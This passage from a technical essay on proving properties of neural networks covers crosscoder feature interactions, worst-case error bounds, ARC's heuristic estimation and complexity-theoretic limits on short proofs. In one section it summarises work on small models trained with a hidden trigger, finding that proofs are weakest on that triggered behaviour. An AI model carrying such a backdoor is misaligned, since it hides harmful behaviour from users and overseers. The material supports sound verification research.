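| 12 million | 144 trillion |

The small crosscoder is well past this point. Its training set has 2.1 million stories, so even at 100 tokens per story it has 210 million data points, about 90 times as many as it needs. Larger dictionaries are harder to justify. Researchers have extracted about twelve million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and they thought the true number might be orders of magnitude higher.

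One run per pair may be an overestimate, at least for layers of ReLU neurons. A feature's contribution to each neuron is a fixed number times the feature's strength, so the verifier can compute these numbers once per feature. Comparing two features then takes about one operation per neuron instead of one per weight. In a layer of width 768, each neuron has 1,536 weights, so the break-even point for 100,000 features might drop from ten billion data points to roughly ten million.

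The term N·k·V still grows with the dataset. With 20 active features and a vocabulary of 50,000, it is a million multiplications per data point. A full run of TinyStories-Instruct-33M takes about 67 million, more than half of them to convert the last layer to logits. So the proof could be at most about 65 times shorter than brute force, however much text it covered. The possible reduction is much greater for a model with many more layers, because k·V doesn't depend on the number of layers.

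The proof also takes up far more space than the text it is about. Naming 20 features out of 1,536 takes about 150 bits, and storing their strengths at 32 bits each takes another 640, while a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 16 bits.

Gross told Filan that the bounds would almost certainly be vacuous unless the number of features was close to the number of data points, mainly because the error bounds worsen so quickly from layer to layer. But using that many features would save no work, because when F equals N, a proof of length F²·P is N times as long as brute force. Unless the bounds improve a great deal, there may be no number of features that makes the proof both short and informative. Gross's team therefore planned to use the interaction errors to find where an explanation is incomplete, without completing the proof.

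### What the crosscoder project found

Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025) reported the project's first published result, which did not concern proofs, in *Replication crosscoder based stage wise model diffing*. They trained small models with a hidden trigger and found that the crosscoder features that changed most were often relevant to the triggered behaviour.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* then found that, with an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplied on average only 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. The other 70% counts as error in a proof that keeps only the dominant feature, so the error bound is more than twice the size of what the proof explains.

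Adding a training penalty on all contributions except the dominant one raised the dominant share to 60% with almost no increase in the crosscoder's reconstruction error, and to 92% with a 25% increase. At 92%, the ignored contributions are less than a tenth the size of the dominant one. The trade-off looked similar across the Pythia family of language models, from 14 million parameters to a billion. The penalty didn't make the features noticeably harder for another language model to describe.

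They tested whether the dominant feature alone could preserve most of the performance by deleting all the other features at each neuron of the second layer. An ordinary crosscoder kept 10% of the performance it preserved with all its features, and a moderately penalised one kept 63%. A stronger penalty made the dominant feature still more important, but halved how much of the layer's performance the crosscoder preserved before any features were deleted.

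The crosscoders also described later layers poorly. Replacing a layer's neurons with the crosscoder's reconstruction preserved over 90% of the neurons' contribution to performance in the first layer, but only 13% in the last. No treatment of interactions between features can fix this, because the features don't capture most of what the last layer does.

Even with the penalty, the measure isn't a finished proof. The dominant feature at a neuron can differ between data points, and the researchers choose it separately for each one. They expect a proof could allow for this by exploiting correlations between data points, but haven't shown how. They also suggest grouping similar tokens, which would mean using ordinary cases again.

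Some networks depend on interactions between features. With the penalty applied to a transformer that does modular addition, reconstruction broke down once the dominant share passed 60%. Each neuron in that network needs to combine at least a sine and a cosine. In the story-writing model with a hidden trigger, the trigger and part of the malicious response showed stronger interactions than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data did not contain the trigger. A proof that relies on small interactions may therefore be weakest on the rare behaviour that people most want to rule out.

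### How often features interact

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested more directly whether feature effects add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer, removed random subsets of them, and recorded how the model's behaviour changed. They fitted these changes as a sum of the effects of single features, then used the fit to predict the results of removing other subsets.

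Adding up single effects predicted the actual results well in all 18 combinations of three language models and six tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Including pairs raised the average to 0.996. The features also did better than arbitrary directions. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, single effects left 2.2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 12% for random rotations of the same directions.

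These results could hold even if the dominant feature's share were only 30%. Several features can contribute to a neuron without interacting, as long as the neuron stays on. A proof that keeps only the dominant feature treats the others as error, even when adding their contributions would give the exact result.

However, the errors are not negligible. Variance is a squared quantity, so 2.2% of the variance corresponds to typical errors about 15% as large as the typical variation. Ma and colleagues also changed only 16 features at one position, while a proof must cover all the active features in every layer. Interactions were usually weaker in later layers, partly because less computation remained after them.

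Additivity held much less well for combinations that do not occur naturally. Ma and colleagues added different combinations of 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B, each meant to push the model's behaviour a certain way. The effects of single directions left 64% of the variance in its performance on exam questions unexplained, and including the effects of pairs still left 39%. A proof about a fixed dataset can ignore such combinations, but one that covers all possible inputs would have to rule them out or bound them.

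### How many features there are

The pairwise part of the proof grows with F², so a dictionary that uses many features for one property makes the proof much longer. Sparse autoencoders use features this way for several reasons.

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) point out in *PolySAE* that a decoder that only adds features cannot distinguish "Starbucks" from a text in which "star" and "coffee" occur together, unless it has a separate feature for the compound. Their autoencoder adds terms for pairs and triples of features to the decoder, so it can build compounds from existing features. In a proof, this moves the interaction between features from the error term into the explanation, but the verifier still has to compute it.

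*Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* shows analytically, for a simplified autoencoder, that sparsity itself also distorts features. If a specific feature, such as one for dogs, already includes what the general feature for animals would add, leaving the animal feature off shortens the list of active features. The animal feature then has exceptions that its label doesn't mention. A proof remains valid because it uses the features' strengths, not their labels, but a reader who trusts the labels will misunderstand which inputs a case contains.

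Many properties don't correspond to single directions. The days of the week lie on a loop in a language model's activations, and temperatures and years lie on curves. A circle fits in a plane, so a few directions are enough to describe it. But in a toy experiment in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 features all covered a circle, and the larger ones had slightly lower loss because each feature covered a smaller arc. If every curved structure took 24 features instead of 4, F² would be 36 times as large.

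Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes:

- In capture, a small fixed group of features describes the whole structure.
- In shattering, each part of the structure has its own features, with hardly any overlap.
- In dilution, many partly redundant features overlap, and no small group is enough.

They trained five types of autoencoder on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. Adding features kept improving reconstruction well beyond the number each structure should need. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same work, gives the example of temperature, where one feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat.

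Capture or shattering would suit a proof better than dilution. Capture keeps F small. Shattering makes F large, but an input activates only the features for its own part of the curve, so the features act somewhat like ordinary cases. A proof about a dataset could then skip the many pairs of features that never activate together. Dilution also makes F large, but without this clean separation. Still, for calendar years, many of the autoencoders had some features that respond to the last digit and others that carry information about the decade. Ten of each could cover a century with 20 features instead of 100, provided their effects add.

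The number of features a network can compute is limited, at least for certain classes of logical functions. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks that represent more features than they have neurons. Although n neurons can represent exponentially many features, the paper proves that they can compute only O(n²/log n) new features from old ones, such as "x and y" for many pairs x and y. Ignoring the unknown constant, 1,000 neurons could compute about 100,000 features. Even with this limit, a proof that needed a case for every pair of those features would have about five billion cases.

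### Transcoders and sparser networks

A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, instead of rebuilding the same activations. In effect, it replaces the layer with a much wider one in which few neurons are active at a time. Gross told Filan that this enlarges the network but could still shorten the proof, because a proof records the computation for every data point, and each data point takes less work. But the proof also has to bound the distance between the transcoder's output and the original layer's, and for the networks that multiply permutations, the corresponding step took most of the computation.

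Parameter decomposition tries to split a network's weights, rather than its activations, into simple components so that only a few matter for any one input. A proof could then examine just those few components in each case. But it would also have to bound the combined effect of all the other components, which is hard to do without computing that effect.

Weight-sparse models remove that difficulty wherever training has set a weight to exactly zero, because a zero weight contributes no error and needs no bound. A neuron with only a few nonzero input weights may also respond to fewer features, which leaves fewer pairs to check. Weight-sparse models are therefore the most direct of the three routes to shorter proofs, but a proof about one doesn't apply to an ordinary model trained for the same task.

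## Error terms that grow when cases are merged

Few weights in an ordinary model are exactly zero. An explanation usually accounts for the model's main behaviour but leaves many small numbers with no apparent function. The brute-force proof doesn't have to handle them separately, because every run of the network includes them. But when a proof merges inputs into one case, these numbers may affect each input differently, and the proof has to allow for the worst effect.

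Suppose an explanation leaves out 1,000 terms of a sum, each equal to 0.01 or −0.01 depending on the input. For a single input, we can add them up, but doing this for every input in a case would be brute force again. If the proof uses only the size of the terms, it has to allow for a total as low as −10. But if the signs behave like coin tosses, most of the terms cancel, and the total is typically about 0.01 × √1,000, or 0.3, in size.

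| Leftover terms of size 0.01 | Largest possible total | Typical total with random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 3 |

If the explained part of the network gives a margin of 1 and there are 1,000 random leftover terms, the network would get about one input in 1,300 wrong, but the proof could not show that it gets any input in the case right.

### Pessimal ablation

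Researchers often test an explanation of a network by ablation, overwriting the parts that the explanation leaves out and checking whether the network still works. The replacement values may be zeros, the parts' average values, or their values on another random input. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a pessimal ablation, which instead uses whichever possible values make the network perform worst. If the network still gives the right answer with these values, it also does with the real ones.

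For example, suppose the explained part gives a margin of 2. The leftover part lowers the margin by 3 on one input in 1,000 and raises it slightly on the others, so its average effect is zero. The network is wrong on 0.1% of inputs. Replacing the leftover part with zeros or with its average gives a margin of 2 everywhere and hides the failures. Replacing it with its values from other random inputs reveals a failure about once in 1,000 tries. Pessimal ablation always reveals the failure, but it lowers the margin to −1 for every input in the case, including the 999 in 1,000 that the network gets right.

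Gross told Filan that interpretability research spends little time on this side of the problem. He compared the problem to explaining how a person grows. Besides describing the processes of growth, one would have to find every poison that could kill the person and show that nothing in the body acts like any of them.

### A table that is nearly rank one

The maximum-finding transformer shows how large the error terms can grow even when the leftover part is tiny. Its attention scores come from a 64 × 64 table with a row for each query token and a column for each token it can attend to. A singular value decomposition writes this table as a sum of rank-one components, which are tables whose rows are all multiples of one row. Each component's singular value gives its size. Across the 151 networks, the first singular value averages about 7,800 and the second about 13. The first component contains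 the rule that larger numbers get more attention, whatever the query token is. Gross told Filan he thought that keeping only this component improved the network's performance.

A proof could save work by using the first component and bounding the rest. The full table is the product of four matrices, two holding the token embeddings and two belonging to the attention head. Multiplying them takes time proportional to v²d, where v is the vocabulary size and d is the width of the network. Reading the embeddings once takes time proportional to vd, which is 50,000 times less for a vocabulary of 50,000.

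To avoid the multiplication, Gross and colleagues take the two largest components out of each embedding matrix and the largest one out of each of the other two matrices. Each embedding matrix is then a sum of three parts and each of the other two is a sum of two, so the product of all four expands into a sum of 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 terms. In 35 of these, at least one factor is a rank-one component, which makes the term easy to compute. The last term is the product of the four leftover matrices, which look like random noise, and the proof has to bound it without computing it.

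Only differences within a row matter, because adding the same number to all scores doesn't change the softmax weights. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the largest such difference in the leftover product is just under 1.85. On the same scale, raising a token by 1 raises its entry in the table by about 7, so the noise is too small to put a smaller number ahead of a larger one. The bounds that they could prove are much larger:

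| How the proof bounds the leftover product | Bound on the largest difference |
|---|---|
| Multiplying it out | 1.85 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 |
| Largest singular value of each matrix, multiplied together | 43 |
| Frobenius norm of each matrix, multiplied together | 2,732 |
| Row-difference trick, used once | 7.9 |
| Row-difference trick, reading each matrix only once | 97 |

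The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Gross and colleagues know of no tighter bound on the largest singular value that is faster to check than computing the singular values. But each row in the attention table spans only about 63 × 7 = 440, so an error bound of 2,732 makes the proof useless, because it allows the noise to reverse the order of all 64 numbers.

### The max row-diff trick

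The trick in the last two rows of the table, which Gross and colleagues call "max row-diff", bounds differences directly. Let a be a row of numbers and B a matrix. The difference between entries i and j of the product aB is the sum of aₖ(Bₖᵢ − Bₖⱼ) over k. Each bracket is at most the range of row k, meaning its largest entry minus its smallest. Therefore

largest difference in aB ≤ Σ |aₖ| · (range of row k of B).

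The proof computes the ranges once and reuses them for every row a. For matrices of sizes 64 × 32 and 32 × 64, this takes about 4,100 operations, compared with 131,000 for multiplying the matrices.

Let the rows of B be (3, 1, 2) and (2.9, 1.1, 2), with ranges 2 and 1.8. For a = (1, 1), the product is (5.9, 2.1, 4), and the largest difference between its entries is 3.8, exactly the bound. For a = (1, −1), the product is (0.1, −0.1, 0), and the largest difference is only 0.2. The bound is still 3.8, because taking absolute values removes the minus sign that made the rows nearly cancel. In a product of four matrices, the proof discards the signs at each step, which is how 1.85 becomes 97.

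A bound of 97 is still better than 2,732. It can cancel the lead from about 97/7 ≈ 14 steps, so a number has to be at least 14 below the largest before the proof can rule out that it gets more attention. About 40% of all inputs contain no smaller number within that distance of the largest. This roughly fits the accuracy that Gross and colleagues could prove, which the December 2024 version of their paper gives as an average over the 151 networks:

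| Tables the proof avoids multiplying out | Bound with the row-difference trick | Bound with singular values alone |
|---|---|---|
| None (the sub-cubic proof) | 70.2% | – |
| Attention | 67.5% | 28.4% |
| Direct path | 63.3% | 0.0003% |
| Both | 61.0% | 0.0003% |
| Attention, reading each matrix once | 31.6% | – |
| Both, reading each matrix once | 28.3% | – |

A bound of 0.0003% corresponds to 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. These are probably inputs in which all four numbers are the same, since there are 64 such inputs and copying is unreliable for the smallest seven numbers. The bound is this low for the direct path because that path adds to the logits without passing through attention. A proof can make up for a larger error in the attention scores by counting only inputs whose other numbers are further below the largest. It can't do this for an error in the logits, so once the bound on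 that error exceeds the right answer's lead, nearly every case fails.

None of these proofs is shorter at this size. The proof that avoids multiplying out the attention table takes about 2²² operations, and the ordinary sub-cubic proof takes about 2²¹. All of them still multiply out the OV table. The results show how much accuracy a proof would lose by skipping these multiplications for a larger vocabulary, where they would matter.

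How close a network is to rank one also affects the bound. In the strategy with the clearest trend, the bound was about 2 percentage points higher for each increase of 100 in the ratio of the first singular value to the second. The average ratio is 620.

Gross and colleagues also tested whether the leftover matrices are noise by replacing their entries with random numbers from the same distribution. In 100 trials, the largest difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The real value, 1.85, is about four standard deviations higher, so the leftover part has some structure. The errors are larger for large numbers, perhaps because large maxima in the training data are usually further ahead of the other numbers, so noise there did less harm. Even so, most of the gap between 1.85 and 97 comes from being unable to prove, within the allowed computation, that the leftover matrices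 behave like noise, rather than from hidden structure.

### Nonlinearities and depth

Gross agreed with Filan that multiplying out a few matrices isn't too bad, even for a vocabulary of 50,000. A nonlinear function between the matrices makes this much harder. Two matrices with a ReLU between them can't be combined into a single table, because which neurons are on depends on the input. The proof would have to consider all the ways the neurons might respond, which can take as much work as running the network on every input.

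The worst-case error grows exponentially with depth. A large square matrix of random weights, scaled so that it usually leaves a vector's length about the same, still roughly doubles the length of vectors in a few directions. A random error that passes through ten such matrices typically keeps its length, but a proof that multiplies the ten worst cases has to allow for growth by a factor of about 2¹⁰ = 1,024. To get a smaller bound, the proof would have to show that the vectors one layer stretches most don't come out in the direction the next layer stretches most.

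Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across layers. If they are right, even a complete understanding of a network's purposeful parts wouldn't be enough for a compact proof.

### Changing the network

One response is to change the network until a proof becomes possible. Gross told Filan about several ways to do this, starting with fine-tuning, which is further training to suppress small weights that have no function. The bound of 97 is a product of four factors, so modest changes to each would shrink it considerably. Halving every entry in the four leftover matrices would divide the bound by 16, to about 6, which is less than one step between neighbouring numbers.

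The interval training of Gowal and colleagues is evidence that training can greatly shrink worst-case bounds, but it reduced accuracy, severely on a large set of photographs. Fine-tuning might reduce accuracy less if it removes only weights that do nothing. *Interactions between crosscoder features* tested a related idea in 2026 by penalizing contributions other than the dominant one. The penalty applied to the crosscoder that describes the model, so it made the description easier to use in a proof but did not remove the model's own noise.

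Fine-tuning can't remove numbers that are noise for one task but necessary for another. Suppose a network stores many features as directions in the same space. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the features interfere little with each other. But proving this for a given set of directions requires comparing every pair, and Gross said that a substantially faster method would mean solving open problems in theoretical computer science. He suggested derandomisation, which replaces the random arrangement with a systematic one whose overlaps are known in advance.

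A classical construction shows how this could work. It divides 10,201 dimensions into 101 blocks of 101 coordinates each. Each polynomial f of degree at most two, with coefficients modulo 101, defines a vector that has the entry 1/√101 at position f(x) in block x, for each x from 0 to 100, and zeros elsewhere. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than two values of x, so the dot product of any two of these unit vectors is at most 2/101, or about 0.02. This one argument covers all 1,030,301 vectors and replaces about 530 billion pairwise comparisons. Random directions in the same space would typically have dot products of magnitude about 0.01.

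The guarantee covers pairs of features, but many features may be active at once. With 20 active features, the other 19 can add interference of at most 0.38 to a feature of strength 1. With 100, the limit is 1.96, almost twice the feature's strength. Even the typical interference would be about 1, because these vectors have no negative entries and their overlaps can't cancel. With random directions, positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel, so the typical interference would be only about 0.1. A systematic arrangement therefore helps most when few features are active. Someone would also have to impose such an arrangement on a trained network without losing what the network has learned.

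A more general proposal is to interpret the model as well as possible, then train it to fit the explanation by pushing its weights towards the idealised model. Results from networks that multiply permutations suggest that this would help, since the networks that followed the expected pattern had much better bounds. But it works only if the explanation is good enough to replace what the network does. The crosscoder for modular addition broke down when researchers pushed it too far towards one dominant feature per neuron.

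Gross expects proofs about models changed in this way to be very difficult, but thinks they might be worth the effort where the stakes are extremely high. For models not trained to be easier to interpret, he doesn't expect proofs much better than running the model on every input and merging a few nearly identical ones.

### What sampling can and can't guarantee

Proving less is the other way to deal with noise. If a network is right on some fraction of N independent random inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true accuracy is within

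√(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

of that fraction. The number of possible inputs doesn't appear in the formula. About 26,500 runs are enough to estimate the accuracy to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, whether there are 16.8 million possible inputs or 64²⁰. Noise isn't a problem either, because each run includes whatever cancellation really happens.

For average accuracy, sampling does better than the proofs. The cubic proof for inputs of four numbers takes about as much computation as 500 runs of the network and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.31%. If the network gets 500 random inputs right, we can be 95% confident that its accuracy is above 99.4%. However, the proof's bound is certain, and the proof identifies inputs on which the network can't fail. If the input distribution changes, one can also reweight the proof's cases, while the old samples may be of little use for estimating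 accuracy on the new distribution.

Sampling becomes impractical when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a network fails on fewer than one input in a million, we need about three million runs without a failure. For one in a trillion, we need about three trillion. If a developer trains a model until no sampled failures remain, the remaining failures will be those that sampling tends to miss.

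Filan suggested combining the two approaches by computing a random selection of entries in the leftover table and checking that they are small. Gross liked the idea but hadn't worked out the details. One difficulty is that different paths through a network share matrices, so their errors may not be independent. Another is that we can't learn much about the largest entry from a sample. If 64 random entries out of 4,096 are small, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the entries are large, but that could still be nearly 200 entries. The sample is more useful if the final claim allows a small share of exceptions.

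### Heuristic arguments

A heuristic argument gives a best estimate that later arguments can change. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the approach, in which one treats quantities as independent by default and revises the estimate when someone points out a connection between them. For the 1,000 leftover terms of size 0.01, the default estimate of the total is 0, give or take 0.3. If someone shows that 500 of the terms are always positive, the estimate becomes 5, give or take 0.2. A proof must instead assume that the terms all add up in the same direction until an argument rules this out.

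ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how this could help with rare failures. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so that its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Plain sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find it, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes only about three million. This estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If all three have the same cause, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times higher, so the approach is only as reliable as the search for connections between the conditions.

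ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it is derived from the network's structure rather than by generalising from observed outputs. Suppose a simple heuristic argument predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator given only this information returns 100/2ⁿ, where n is the number of input bits, because without a structural reason to expect otherwise it keeps the prediction of 0 for the other inputs. This resembles the straight line for proofs without understanding, where each run adds one input to the total, except that a proof assumes the worst about the remaining inputs instead of the default.

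ARC's 2024 response to the maximum-finding proofs proposed surprise accounting so that an explanation gets no credit for merely listing what the network does. The method adds two amounts, both in bits: how improbable the explanation's claims about the network are, and how improbable the behaviour remains given those claims. Suppose a network answers "yes" on 1,000 inputs, and the default estimate gives each "yes" a probability of one half. Without an explanation, the surprise is 1,000 bits. Listing the 1,000 answers leaves the total at 1,000. An explanation that identifies a 30-bit coincidence in the weights, and makes every "yes" certain, lowers the total to 30.

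In 2025, ARC adopted a more concrete standard, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, at most about as long as its list of weights, that lets a mechanistic estimator match the accuracy of random sampling with the same amount of computation. A stronger version is that one can find the explanation during training, with about as much computation as the training itself takes. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on trained ones, which have more structure to exploit.

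### Results against sampling

ARC's earlier experiments with language models had mixed results. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC reported that methods based on a model's internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling, but not as well as importance sampling. Importance sampling also requires running the model, but it uses inputs on which the rare output is more likely, then corrects for having chosen them more often.

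ARC then turned to simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate weight matrices with simple activation functions. The weights are random numbers, but the method receives their values and estimates the average output of that particular network without running it.

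This method passes on cumulants rather than the ranges used in interval propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise how the neurons' values are distributed. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. Keeping all orders would take too much computation, so the method drops those above some limit. In a random network of large width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically of order 1/√n, and products of such small numbers shrink quickly as n grows. The dropped terms therefore matter less in wider networks, whereas a worst-case bound would have to add up more of them.

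For a target error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their method takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n less, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough ε. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly used ReLU. With four hidden layers of width 256, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often has a longer running time than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised its code for the hardware.

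The advantage was greater for rare events. With N runs, sampling is almost useless for probabilities far below 1/N. With similar computation, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30%.

The theorem bounds the error on average over random choices of the weights, so the estimate could be badly wrong for some networks. A proof in the style of Gross and colleagues gives a valid bound for every network, however unusual its weights. In their maximum-finding transformer, assuming random noise would have given an estimate of about 1.3 for a quantity that was actually 1.85. That estimate is much closer than the proved bound of 97, but it is too low, and an underestimate is the more dangerous error in a safety claim.

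Training also creates the connections that the method ignores. In a trained network, particular higher-order cumulants can become important, and the estimator would need information about which ones to track. ARC hopes to update this information with each training step, but has not yet extended the method to trained networks. It did use the estimates to train one network to imitate a random network, though ordinary training worked at least as well.

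*ARC's research agenda*, a critical essay, objects that some of what a model learns has no mechanism to explain. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack" because of a fact about the world, which a model can only memorise. A method that can't separate such facts from the structure built on them might devote all its effort to the facts, or miss the deceptive behaviour it was meant to find. According to the essay, ARC has avoided this problem so far by studying small networks on formal tasks. ARC's own goals include separating what a model has learned about the world from how it computes.

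In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is tractable. The director estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

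## Limits from complexity theory on how few cases suffice

The parity of twenty bits took over a million cases with one way of splitting and 76 with another, so choosing better cases may make a very long proof short. But complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires by any method, gives strong reasons to think that for some networks no choice of cases leads to a short proof.

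### Certificates for failure and for safety

A single failing input proves that a network fails. Complexity theorists call a short, easily checked proof a certificate. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers all have certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. The question of whether a given ReLU network fails on any input is in NP. If the inputs are real numbers, a failing input might have infinitely many decimal places, but the certificate can contain its activation pattern instead. Linear programming then finds a failing input with that pattern.

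The class coNP contains the questions whose "no" answers have short certificates that can be checked quickly. "Is this network right on every input?" is in coNP, because one input that the network gets wrong proves a "no". It is much less clear what short certificate could prove a "yes". Running the network on every input would prove it, but that takes 2ⁿ runs for inputs of n bits.

### A logical formula written as a network

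Katz and colleagues proved in the 2017 Reluplex paper that the question about failure is NP-complete, so it is at least as hard as every other question in NP. Their proof encodes 3-SAT, which asks whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause has three alternatives, such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃".

A simplified encoding needs only one hidden layer. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause above becomes

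1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)),

which is 1 if at least one alternative is true and 0 if all three are false. If the formula has m clauses, the sum of these terms is m when every clause holds. But setting all the inputs to ½ also gives m, because three halves add up to more than 1. The network therefore needs a reward for inputs that are exactly 0 or 1. The term

ReLU(¼ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ¾)

is ¼ at both ends and smaller everywhere in between. With n variables, the total output reaches m + n/4 if some choice satisfies the formula, and otherwise stays below it. A formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses becomes a network of 630 neurons. The safety claim "the output never reaches 455" is true exactly when nothing satisfies the formula.

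### From short proofs to NP = coNP

Suppose every true claim like this had a short proof, with a length of at most some fixed power of the network's size. The proof could use any cases, as long as a computer could check it in polynomial time. Then every unsatisfiable formula would have a certificate, namely the proof about its network. The same would follow for every other problem in coNP, so NP and coNP would be equal. Most complexity theorists believe they are different. If they are right, then for every method of proof, some true safety claims have no short proof, whatever cases the proof uses.

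Which claims are hard may depend on the method, because a checker could have any particular true claim built in. The argument also doesn't show that anybody would train the hard networks.

Nobody has proved that NP and coNP differ. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. That problem was still open on 25 November 2026, when *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) described a public attempt by a fleet of AI agents to solve it. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put the probability of P ≠ NP at 96% that week. His estimate had been 97% until AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

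According to that hypothesis, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ steps, which means a number that eventually falls below 2ᶜⁿ for every positive c. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives such an algorithm, which also counts the solutions. The record of a correct algorithm's run is a proof, so every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula has a proof of length 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾, though that may still be much more than polynomial.

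The result has no practical use for verification so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version of the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. A formula that describes a network needs variables for the intermediate values as well as the inputs. If one run of the network takes far more steps than there are input bits, the algorithm may have no advantage over brute force even in theory.

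### Counting the right answers

Computing a network's exact accuracy is harder than deciding whether it ever errs. To show this, we can modify the 3-SAT network by restricting its inputs to bits, dropping the reward terms, and making the output ReLU(S − m + 1), where S is the sum of the clause terms. The output is then 1 if the input satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. If the correct output is always 0, the number of errors equals the number of satisfying assignments, so computing the exact accuracy is #P-hard, as is counting linear regions.

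A single solution proves that a formula has at least one, but nobody knows a short certificate that a formula has exactly 1,000 solutions. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a fast method for counting solutions would also solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of ever larger classes that starts with P, NP and coNP. A compact proof avoids exact counting by proving only a lower bound on accuracy. Sampling also avoids it, but the result is not certain.

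One kind of counting now has a lower bound that doesn't rest on any unproved assumption. If a table of zeros and ones records which of n people can do which of n jobs, its permanent is the number of ways to give everyone a different job. Aaronson reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both proved in November 2026 that polynomially many additions and multiplications are not enough to compute permanents. Anthropic's lower bound is exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c. This is only slightly more than polynomial, while the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps. The theorem does not cover programs that use other operations.

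### Pigeons and holes

Lower bounds for particular methods of proof can be established without unproved assumptions. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. The formula for its negation has one variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole. Some clauses require every pigeon to be in a hole, and the others forbid any two pigeons from sharing one. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof that these clauses contradict each other is exponentially long in n, even though resolution can reuse lemmas.

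With eleven pigeons and ten holes, a plain case split has ten choices for the first pigeon, nine for the second, and so on, which gives 3,628,800 cases that each leave the last pigeon without a hole of its own. A proof can merge all the cases in which the same holes are taken, because it doesn't matter which pigeon took which hole. It can also merge cases in which different holes are taken, as long as the number of holes taken is the same.

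| What the proof keeps track of | Cases for 10 holes | Growth with n holes |
|---|---|---|
| Which pigeon is in which hole | 3,628,800 | n! |
| Which holes are taken | 1,024 | 2ⁿ |
| How many holes are taken | 10 | n |

Lemmas in resolution can take a proof from the first row to roughly the second, but the third row needs a stronger method. Balakrishnan Krishnamurthy showed in 1985 that resolution has short proofs of the principle if a proof may also swap the names of interchangeable pigeons or holes. We can then assume that the last pigeon is in the last hole, because the argument for any other hole is the same with the names changed. This leaves ten pigeons and nine holes, and repeating the step nine more times leaves one pigeon and no holes.

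The cutting-planes method also gives a short proof, by counting. It turns clauses into inequalities between whole numbers, adds them and rounds. Take three pigeons and one hole, and let a, b and c each be 1 if the matching pigeon is in the hole and 0 if it isn't. No two pigeons can share the hole, so a + b, a + c and b + c are all at most 1. Adding these gives 2(a + b + c) ≤ 3, so a + b + c is at most 1.5, and since it is a whole number, at most 1. Continuing in the same way shows that each hole contains at most one pigeon, so ten holes contain at most ten, but the other clauses require at least eleven. William Cook, Collette Coullard and György Turán published short proofs of this kind in 1987.

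A stronger method can make some proofs short while others stay long. Pavel Pudlák showed in 1997 that some contradictions need exponentially long cutting-planes proofs.

### A small network that defeats neuron splits

Verifiers that split on neurons can fail in the same way. The following network adapts an example that Robert Jeroslow published in 1974 to show that branch and bound can get stuck on trivial problems. It has 21 inputs between −1 and 1 and computes

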